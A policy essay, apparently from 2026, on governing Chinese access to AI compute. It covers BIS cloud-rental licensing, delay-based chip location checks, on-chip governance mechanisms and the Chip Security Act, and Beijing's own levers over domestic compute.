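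The licence requirement continues after the chips are sold. If a Thai data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

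The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media. TechPowerUp notes that the exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, video or code.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, and companies that Washington can regulate directly will probably control more of the compute in these countries as a result. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions.

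### How much compute a Chinese customer can still rent

The data-centre licence requirement applies above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Dividing this limit by a chip's TPP rating gives the number of chips that reaches it.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,980 | 8 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
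| B200 | about 9,000 | 4 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | about 13,500 | 4 | about 54,000 | about 220 |

The limit for B300s is about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A developer using 760 H100s at 30 per cent of their peak speed, the share Huawei achieved with its own training cluster, would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. The 2023 American executive order required reports above that level.

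A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model in 2026, but it could train a good one by the standards of two years earlier. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At the same speed, 760 H100s could do the work in about five months. The rule therefore leaves out models that safety regulators might later want to know about, particularly as more efficient methods reduce the compute needed to train them.

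BIS anticipated that companies might split a large cluster into small ones, so the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. Two halls working together on one training run would count as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could easily run finished models on them.

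### What a cloud provider can see

A provider can tell who its customers are, how they pay, how many chips they rent and for how long, all without reading their data. From the number of chips and the length of the rental, it can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and in practice perhaps a third of that.

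The provider can often guess what kind of work the chips are doing as well. Chips training a large model exchange data in regular bursts day and night, while the load on chips answering users' questions usually rises and falls with the time of day. The provider would find it much harder to tell what a model is learning. A training run on chemistry papers and one on legal documents look nearly the same from outside, and customers can encrypt their data and bring their own software. A provider that insisted on inspecting that data and software would see its customers' trade secrets.

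The exemption for recommender systems depends on knowing what the customer uses the chips for. A company such as ByteDance runs recommender systems and also trains models that generate text and video, and it could use the same rented chips for both. A provider would mostly have to rely on the company's own account of its use, or demand more access than cloud companies usually have.

Ownership is hard to check because the customer supplies the documents. A Chinese company could rent through a reseller or a company registered in someone else's name. It could also move its headquarters to Singapore while keeping most of its engineers in China, and might then satisfy the parent test without hiding anything.

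Such checks are slow even for governments. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected its sites with Singapore police in 2025, and the criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia. A cloud provider has none of these investigative powers, and it loses a customer if it finds something wrong.

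### Excluding customers or watching them

Regulators running a safety-based compute regime would need to know who is training very large models, at what scale, and preferably with what precautions. Cloud screening can provide the first two if customers keep renting from the providers that screen them. Under the 2024 proposal, a Chinese developer could have kept renting from American cloud companies, and the US government would have learned about its largest training runs if they met the reporting criteria.

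BIS has a different purpose for the November rule, which is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it because, he said, these chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). A provider has to find out whether its customer is Chinese, but once it turns the customer away, neither the provider nor the US government learns anything about what that customer trains elsewhere.

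Washington has also used milder forms of screening. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme that vetted foreign data centres in advance and then let them import chips without a licence for each shipment. TechPowerUp reports that the new rule abolishes this scheme. The January 2026 licensing policy for the H200, set out in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users of their chips to keep out prohibited parties. This condition still applies once the chips are in China, although Washington would find it hard to check compliance there.

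Moolenaar co-sponsored a bill that is closer to monitoring. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors want to stop China from getting around export controls, but companies could use the same channel to warn about dangerous AI training by anyone.

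EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not say how much compute the new rule affects. Data centres that apply for licences by February will have to disclose their Chinese customers, which could give Washington its first good count of what Chinese companies rent. That count will soon be out of date if Washington then refuses the licences.

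BIS could also attach conditions to licences case by case. For example, it could license a data centre to serve a Chinese developer on condition that the centre reported every training run above 10^25 operations and was able to suspend a run at the government's request. The rule's stated purpose does not suggest that BIS plans to do this, but the licensing system would allow it without new legislation.

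A developer that was working for the army or knew its training was dangerous would avoid a monitored cloud if it had any choice. Monitoring is more useful against carelessness, because a company that sees nothing wrong with its work has less reason to hide it. But every monitored customer also gets compute that strengthens Chinese AI, and people who think the next few years are decisive may reasonably conclude that reports on training runs don't justify this.

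### Rented chips and leverage

Renting gives a supplier more control than selling. A supplier can shut off a rented chip the day it changes its mind, while a chip sold to a Chinese company keeps working for years. The supplier can also change the terms whenever a contract is renewed, and the chips stay in a country whose courts and inspectors can reach them. Scharre wanted to keep China dependent on American technology, and for that purpose renting out chips in Malaysia was better than selling H200s in Shanghai.

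The rule also avoided the obstacle that stopped most H200 sales, which Beijing blocked at the border, because a rental involves no import. Beijing could still forbid Chinese companies to rent abroad, and it has strong powers over where they send data. Yet many of them rented on a large scale while the H200s waited in Hong Kong, so regulating rentals was probably one of the few remaining ways for Washington to attach conditions to Chinese training.

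If BIS refuses most licences, it will use up much of that leverage. For a Chinese company renting thousands of chips, p (the chance of a cut-off in the earlier formula) is now close to 1 unless its provider gets a licence. The company has a strong reason to move its work to chips the US does not control, and little reason to come back if the rule is later relaxed.

Defenders of the rule can answer that Washington had this leverage for years and never used it for safety. No American rule in force required foreign data centres to report Chinese training runs, and no administration offered Chinese developers access in return for safety measures. Washington is therefore giving up information that it could have collected but did not, and the loss will matter only if a later government would have asked for it.

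Other countries could also set such rules. Malaysia, for example, could require every data centre in the country to identify customers and report large training runs, whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei. It could do this without supplying anything, because the data centres would be on its territory. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about cloud screening in general. But such a law would stop applying to Chinese developers once they trained their models in China, and Chatham House warns that when countries act alone, evasion tends to happen in the gaps between their rules.

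### Nvidia's own limit

Nvidia began restricting Chinese rentals before BIS did. Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says that in the months before November, Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave the instruction orally and its sales departments and regional teams monitored compliance. The limit applied worldwide, but only to future contracts. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the limit was mandatory.

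The government's limit is far stricter than Nvidia's for any large data centre. Under Nvidia's terms, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 64 times what the rule allows without a licence. Nvidia's terms also did nothing for safety, because they limited the provider's mix of customers and not what those customers did with the chips.

Some providers depended on Chinese customers. A Singapore group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would certainly hurt its business. These providers now have to find new customers, apply for licences, or close part of their capacity. Some may also consider buying their next chips from Huawei.

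### Ascend chips outside China

Huawei's foreign sales of AI chips appear to have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. If the chips had been 910Cs, they would have provided about as much compute as 2,400 H100s. That month BIS also warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

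Huawei also cannot meet demand in China, so each chip it exported would leave one fewer for Chinese developers. Beijing might accept that for a few showcase projects, but probably not for hundreds of thousands of chips.

If Huawei's output grows as planned, exports of its chips become more likely towards the end of the decade. Data centres in Southeast Asia that had lost both American chips and Chinese customers would be obvious buyers. The US government could still threaten to put these data centres on the Entity List, but it could not withhold Huawei's chips from them. Screening that depended on American hardware would then miss some customers in Malaysia and Thailand as well as those in China.

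### How soon China could replace what it rents

The strongest argument for the rule is that Chinese companies cannot replace the rented chips quickly, even if they have good reason to try. Nobody has published a reliable total for the chips they rent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents covers all the compute China has access to, not only rentals.

Megaspeed's reported deals give some idea of the scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a figure of more than $7 billion for Nvidia sales to China connected with Megaspeed's former head. At $38,000 per chip, the upper H200 estimate used earlier, these sums would buy between 180,000 and 320,000 chips, each equal to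 an H100 in computing speed.

That is 21 to 36 per cent of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The comparison is rough because deals do not always lead to deliveries, newer chips would provide more compute for the money, and any chips that Megaspeed diverted to China were smuggled, not rented. Megaspeed was also only one provider, so the total that Chinese companies rent could be considerably higher.

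Suppose the rented capacity totals 500,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing it would take everything Huawei can make in a year with Chinese memory, and other customers have already ordered those chips. Much of the rented capacity was also for training, where Huawei's Ascend chips are weakest. New orders from companies that lose their rentals will mostly raise prices for now, because memory supply limits Huawei's output. Higher prices help pay for expansion, so the rule may raise Chinese production in a few years even if it adds almost nothing in 2027.

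The quickest replacement for the rented compute would be the 600,000 or so American H200s in Hong Kong, which would provide about as much compute as the same number of H100s. If the loss of rentals persuades Beijing to let them into the mainland, Chinese developers could recover much of the lost compute within months. The January licence conditions would apply to those chips, but they would be in Chinese data centres, where Washington could not easily check compliance and could not switch the chips off. Proposals for on-chip location checks would address only part of that problem.

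Chinese developers will value access to foreign data centres very highly until Beijing lets those chips in or Huawei can make far more of its own. They might accept reporting conditions in 2027 that they would refuse in 2030, when more of them could train models in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers need their licences by 17 February, so BIS will have to decide before then whether to offer such conditions.

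## Location checks on exported chips and the argument for acting now

A government can screen cloud customers without making any chips, because it controls the data centres on its own territory. It has less control over hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or limit where or how the chip is used. Usually only the chip's designer can add them, and Washington can demand that of Nvidia but not of Huawei. Premise 4, that later tools for governing AI work only through inputs the West can withhold, is therefore more plausible for these mechanisms than for cloud screening.

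### Locating a chip by signal delay

The simplest of these mechanisms, location verification, checks which country a chip is in. It relies on the speed of light rather than GPS, because GPS signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip uses a secret key stored in its hardware to turn the number into a signature that no other chip could produce, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply took limits how far away it can be. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, and the message has to go out and back, so after a round trip of t seconds

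distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × t ÷ 2.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the routers and chip add delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore not in China, though it could be in Malaysia rather than Singapore. A chip in Hanoi is harder to verify because the city is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Only a reply in little more than a millisecond would rule out China, so the landmark would have to be in or near Hanoi.

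A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could mean that the chip is in China or that the network is busy. The server can repeat the test and count only the fastest reply.

### What the check assumes

The key has to stay inside the chip, since anyone who copied it could answer from a computer next to the landmark. The random number has to be unpredictable, or the chip's owner could prepare replies in advance. The landmark also has to be where officials think it is, and the people running it have to be honest. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that someone who took over a landmark could falsify the timings directly.

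They also point out that smugglers could slow replies down with a detour or speed them up with private fibre lines. Neither trick should defeat a strict limit based on the speed of light. A detour makes the chip look further from the landmark, and a signal on a private line still can't travel faster than light does in fibre. A radio link is faster, at about 300,000 km a second, so a cautious official would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 1,500 km. The tricks are more dangerous to a system that estimates position from typical internet delays. If replies from Hainan normally took 40 milliseconds and officials accepted anything under 30, a chip in Hainan could pass the check by using a direct line.

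Some chips will not respond to a location check. They may be broken, in a warehouse, being shipped or running offline in China. Officials need a register to know that a chip is missing, and then someone has to go and look for it.

Location checks are cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. A rudimentary version has already worked on the H100.

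### What else is possible within a year

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, first published Avellar and Grunewald's study in August 2026. It covers ten methods that the authors think officials or companies could introduce in about a year. They give only three their highest rating for effectiveness: delay-based location checks, on-site inspections and random requests to send chips back. Of these, only the location check requires no intrusive access. The ratings are their judgements, and nobody has used the location check or the return requests to enforce export controls.

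Smugglers can prepare for inspections. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and replaced the servers with non-working copies that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A location check that required each chip to sign its reply with a cryptographic key would have exposed such copies, which have no key.

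A return request would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. If an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 chosen at random has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one it cannot produce. If it has sold only one in a hundred, the chance is 26 per cent. These chances hardly depend on the size of the fleet, but returning 30 chips is a greater burden for a small operator. At the failure rate the study cites, an operator with 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year and would barely notice 30 more, whereas an operator with 2,000 chips replaces about nine.

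The study's authors think BIS, the enforcement agency, would still be short of resources with the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it in fiscal year 2027. They therefore favour methods that exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out, and suggest running the location check continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They also hope that using these methods in export enforcement would help prepare them for international AI agreements.

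The list lacks a highly effective method for that second purpose. A safety regulator needs to know what the chips are doing, and the study rates one of its two methods for checking use as low in effectiveness and the other as medium.

### Chips that count or limit their own work

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from deployable now to speculative. Counting a chip's operations in a way its owner cannot falsify is at the third level, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari compares three designs.

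The cheapest option uses counters that the H100 already has. They record how many operations the chip performs and how much data it moves, but Nvidia added them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. They might be good enough for a cloud company that wants to comply.

Another design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence to continue. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent. Disabling them all is hard because there are so many, but each one is physically exposed.

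Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, put the controls in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and all data going into or out of the AI chip. It could, for instance, stop a training run at 10^26 operations unless the developer had a licence. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who got into it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much FlexHEG would slow the chip down.

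No enclosure will keep out a determined government forever. Ansari thinks it should be enough for tampering to leave traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That lowers the engineering standard considerably, but inspectors must then be able to examine the chips from time to time.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had them. If serious work began at the start of 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

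### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by someone without legal experience, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version.

Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it would not have to be in the chip itself. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among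 the options, and the department would choose between them. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording that specifically requires location verification, probably from the bill as introduced.

Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they found signs of tampering. The department would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them. If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, basic checks could come as late as the end of 2027 and stronger ones as late as the end of 2030. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days for the basic checks and obliged it to require suitable stronger ones, which the new version only allows it to do.

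Rehman's other complaints are more relevant to safety. The act calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for if it knew the dates. It also allows, but does not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Without that record, officials could not easily tell which chips had stopped reporting, and negotiators of a later AI treaty would have to build their register from scratch.

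In November 2026 the act was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had reported in July on the plan to combine them. The act was presumably among the bills that Tim Scott cleared on 3 December, along with the MATCH Act, but it was not yet law.

Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Nvidia's location verification was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. If both bills pass, the United States will require security mechanisms on exported chips while banning sales to China of the chips best able to support them.

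### Nvidia's position and its software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement chip tracking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account.

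Nvidia already had a suitable tool, Fleet Intelligence, which helps customers monitor the condition of their chips. It became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and signal delay. The results will support BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

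Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, less than 2 per cent of what Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese article on the announcement, notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say whether customers had to install the tool on older equipment. It also warns that the software is not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off-switch. Since customers install the software themselves, a dishonest one could presumably remove it, and Nvidia would then have to treat the missing data as a warning.

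Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive the previous week. He said that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia says it trusts Congress and the administration to limit which chips companies may export and how many. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies had lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the defence bill's limits on sales to China. Nvidia may accept tracking in exchange for being allowed to sell more chips, which would make it a useful ally for anyone who wants conditions on exports instead of bans.

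### The closing window

Some supporters of these mechanisms argue that governments must act soon or lose the chance. A supplier can attach conditions only to chips that someone still wants to buy. Each chip sold without a mechanism may run for years, and the stronger mechanisms will take years to design. Ansari observes that developing and deploying them will take about as long as chip production will remain concentrated enough for anyone to impose them.

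The argument is right about the order of events, but it does not show how much Chinese compute the mechanisms would reach. A simple formula helps:

share of new Chinese compute covered = imported share × fitted share.

The fitted share is the proportion of imported compute with a working mechanism. If H200s had supplied 60 per cent of China's new compute in 2026, as in the early forecast, a working mechanism on every H200 would have covered that 60 per cent.

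Actual imports were far smaller. On the estimates used earlier, Chinese designers supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Licensed H200s add at most 140,000, or about 11 per cent of the combined total. These figures leave out smuggled chips, which are the least likely to carry a working mechanism, and the weaker workstation cards that Chinese companies ordered in October.

| Imported share of new compute | All imports fitted | Half fitted | A tenth fitted |
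|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (early forecast for 2026) | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| 11% (rough estimate for 2026) | 11% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1% (imports almost stopped) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, even a perfect mechanism covers almost nothing. China was close to that situation in December 2026 because Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s. Acting quickly cannot help much in that situation unless the US and Chinese governments first allow the trade to resume.

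The formula also implies that fitting chips with mechanisms early is worth less than the chips' long life suggests if China's domestic production is growing fast. Suppose chips last five years and China adds twice as much compute each year as the year before. The newest year's chips then provide just over half of the compute in use. If mechanisms had long covered 60 per cent of new compute and imports then stopped, they would cover 29 per cent of the total after one year and about 14 per cent after two.

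The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could still change the Chinese figure. If Beijing admitted them all, they would make up about a third of a year's new compute. Nvidia could probably add location verification to them through a firmware update, since it has already worked on the H100, which belongs to the same generation.

A location check on chips sold legally to China would confirm only that they were in the country. To tell a ByteDance data centre from a military laboratory a few hundred kilometres away, officials would need landmark servers inside China, which Beijing would have to allow. Limits on how much computing the chips do would matter more for safety, but they depend on counters that nobody has yet secured against tampering by the chips' owners.

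### When tracking drives buyers away

The two shares in the formula are linked, because fitting the mechanism to more chips reduces imports if buyers dislike it. Suppose foreign chips would supply 60 per cent of China's new compute if none carried the mechanism, falling steadily to 10 per cent if all did. Fitting every imported chip would then cover 10 per cent of new compute. Fitting 60 per cent of them would leave imports at 30 per cent of new compute and cover 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a government could cover less of China's new compute by requiring the mechanism on every chip than by requiring it on only some.

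Beijing has shown some signs of reacting this way. When it complained about back doors in the H20, it cited American proposals for location tracking, though it also had commercial reasons to keep the chips out. A tracking requirement at least gives Beijing an argument that Chinese companies would find hard to dismiss.

Hiding the mechanism would be worse, because a single discovery would confirm the accusation and make buyers in every country suspicious of American chips. Customers are more likely to accept an open design, because they can check that a location test does not also read their data or switch off the chip. Fleet Intelligence is open-source, and Ansari reports that the designers of FlexHEG recommend open designs for the guarantee processor. But openness would not reassure a buyer whose main worry is that Washington will use the reported location as grounds for a cut-off.

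How buyers respond to the mechanism depends partly on its purpose. The Chip Security Act uses location checks to keep chips out of China. If it succeeds, fewer foreign chips will reach Chinese developers, and China's imported share will fall further. Under a safety regime, the goal would be for Chinese developers to keep buying chips that carry the mechanism. If Washington uses the check to exclude Chinese companies, it cannot expect them to welcome the same check as a condition of sale.

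### Buyers in other countries

There is still time to act outside China, because data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil want Nvidia's chips and Huawei has few to spare for them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies there must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional office in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. This is one seller's view, but it fits the leverage formula, because installing free software is a much smaller burden than going without the chips.

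Nearly all chips in these countries are imported, so coverage depends almost entirely on how many of them carry the mechanism. It would also apply to Chinese developers who rent chips there. By one estimate, China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If 500,000 of those were rented in these countries, fitting them with the mechanism would cover 18 per cent of China's compute, and Beijing would not have to license any imports.

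The November rule on remote access may push the developers who most need monitoring out of the places where they are easiest to monitor. BIS could avoid that by granting licences to data centres that install location checks now and agree to add secure counters when they become available.

Leverage over chips outside China may last long enough to introduce location checks but not FlexHEG. Huawei could be exporting chips in quantity by the end of the decade, whereas FlexHEG would not be widespread before 2032 even on the optimistic schedule. This is a good reason to begin the engineering now, but a weaker reason to rush simple tracking into law, because officials can use firmware to add a location check after a chip is sold if the owner cooperates.

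### Could China fit its own chips?

Location checks based on signal delay could also work on Chinese chips. Huawei could give each Ascend a secret key, and Chinese officials could set up their own landmarks. It is unclear whether Beijing has considered this, but it would have reasons to, since Ascends are scarce and the state may want to know whether a subsidised chip went to the laboratory that applied for it or to a dealer.

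Huawei could probably give half a per cent of each chip to security blocks with little loss of output, because memory limits its production more than silicon does. FlexHEG could slow Huawei's systems more than Nvidia's. Its guarantee processor has to monitor all the data entering and leaving a chip, and Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them. A small delay on every message would matter more in a system of 8,192 chips than in one of 72.

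Foreign governments would have little reason to trust the results on their own. The manufacturer could keep copies of the keys, or make extra chips without the mechanism and leave them off the register. Outsiders would need some form of treaty inspection and an independent estimate of how many AI chips Chinese fabs produced, for example from the servicing records of foreign lithography machines. China would have the same doubts about mechanisms that Nvidia designed under American law. Each side would probably have to let the other's engineers examine the design and test chips picked at random from the production line.

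## How far the Chinese state can oversee its own AI compute

If Western governments lose control over China's AI chips, the Chinese government may gain it. When most Chinese AI runs on chips from a few Chinese companies, Beijing can decide who gets them, much as Washington decides who may buy from Nvidia. Beijing could then limit dangerous training in China, although Western governments would have to persuade it to do so. In that case, premise 4 would be wrong about compute governance as a whole.

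### Beijing's own chokepoints

Chinese AI compute depends mainly on Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. SMIC's largest shareholder is a state-owned company, and CXMT grew with money from the city of Hefei. SMIC is probably the tightest chokepoint of the three, because Alibaba and several other companies design their own AI chips but very few Chinese fabs could make them.

Officials could also track Chinese chips more easily than Nvidia's, which reached Chinese users through dealers, smugglers and rented data centres abroad. Huawei presumably knows where most of its largest systems are, since each one fills a hall.

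So far the government has pressed these companies to make more chips, not to withhold them. Withholding chips would also work slowly, because a developer could keep using the ones it already had. To stop a training run quickly, officials would need some control over the data centre or the developer, and they have several instruments that might give them that.

| Instrument | What officials learn | What they can stop | Main purpose |
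|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reviews and power supply | Planned size and electricity use | Construction, or a site's power | Saving energy |
| National computing network | Capacity of connected data centres | Little directly | Using scarce compute efficiently |
| Guidance against foreign chips | Which chips state-funded projects install | Use of foreign chips in those projects | Industrial policy |
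| Model registration | Training data and test results | Public release in China | Content control |
| Draft export controls | Who sends which AI technology abroad | Transfers out of China | National security and trade |

### Electricity

A construction project in China that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year needs an energy review before building starts. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 400 Nvidia H100s with their servers and cooling, far too few to train a frontier model. Anyone building a data centre for frontier training therefore has to tell officials in advance.

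The review covers the building and its electricity, so officials do not learn what the chips will compute. But two state-owned companies run most of China's grid, and cutting the power would stop any training run.

China used electricity this way against Bitcoin miners, who run large numbers of specialised computers to earn the currency. In mid-2021 the central government ordered a crackdown, and several provinces cut off the miners' power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from more than 40 per cent that spring to zero in July, then returned to 22 per cent by September. The true share may never have reached zero, because the centre relied on location data from groups of miners, and some miners had probably disguised their locations.

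Officials emptied the large mining sites within weeks but did not end mining. A large training run would be easier to catch because, unlike mining, it cannot easily be split among small sites. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations, draws around 28 megawatts with cooling. A grid company would notice that load, but it might believe an owner who said the site was running ordinary cloud services.

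### The national computing network

China also counts its compute. In 2022 it launched East Data, West Computing, a programme to move data centres from its crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheap renewable power. The government is now connecting data centres in a national network that can send work wherever there is spare capacity. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that the network has eight hubs and ten clusters, and that it is emphasised in the current five-year plan.

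American export controls are partly responsible for this. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that the controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it has, through national planning, oversight of local governments and wider use of cloud services. If she is right, the controls have given Beijing a reason to build a register of compute that a safety regulator could later use.

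According to official figures reported by CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English service, China had 1.88 million petaflops of 16-bit AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, and a national monitoring platform was connected to 1.37 million of them. The total is nominally equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's higher estimate of 2.8 million included chips rented abroad, so the official count is at least plausible.

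The network has grown quickly. The first ten provincial-level regions connected their own platforms only in August 2025 (Zhu 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*).

A data centre can be connected to a monitoring platform without being under official direction. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that a trial platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities but can schedule work on only 110,000 petaflops, about 8 per cent of the connected capacity reported by CGTN. China Daily describes a national platform with 149 providers and 163,000 petaflops. That figure may count only capacity that providers offer to outside users, but the newspaper does not explain why it is so much smaller than the official one.

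It is also unclear what the platform records. SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* lists guidelines for monitoring and scheduling among 12 national standards projects that began in January 2026, so common rules on what data centres report were probably still being written. A safety regulator would benefit only a little from knowing how busy a data centre is. It would also need to know which customer was using the chips, how many at once and for how long.

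Officials disagree somewhat about how firmly the state should run China's computing power network. In May, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for stronger monitoring and scheduling, China Daily reported. A month later, a spokesperson for the planning agency said market forces would play the decisive role (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

In March, about 510,000 petaflops of computing capacity was not connected to the platform. A tenth of that, in one place and running at 30 per cent of its peak, could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 weeks. The official figures do not show who owns the unconnected chips. The gap hardly matters for frontier training if they are scattered among small local data centres, but if they include the private clusters of the largest AI companies, the platform misses the compute that a safety regulator would most want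 to watch.

### Ordering foreign chips out

Officials have already restricted which chips some data centres can use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

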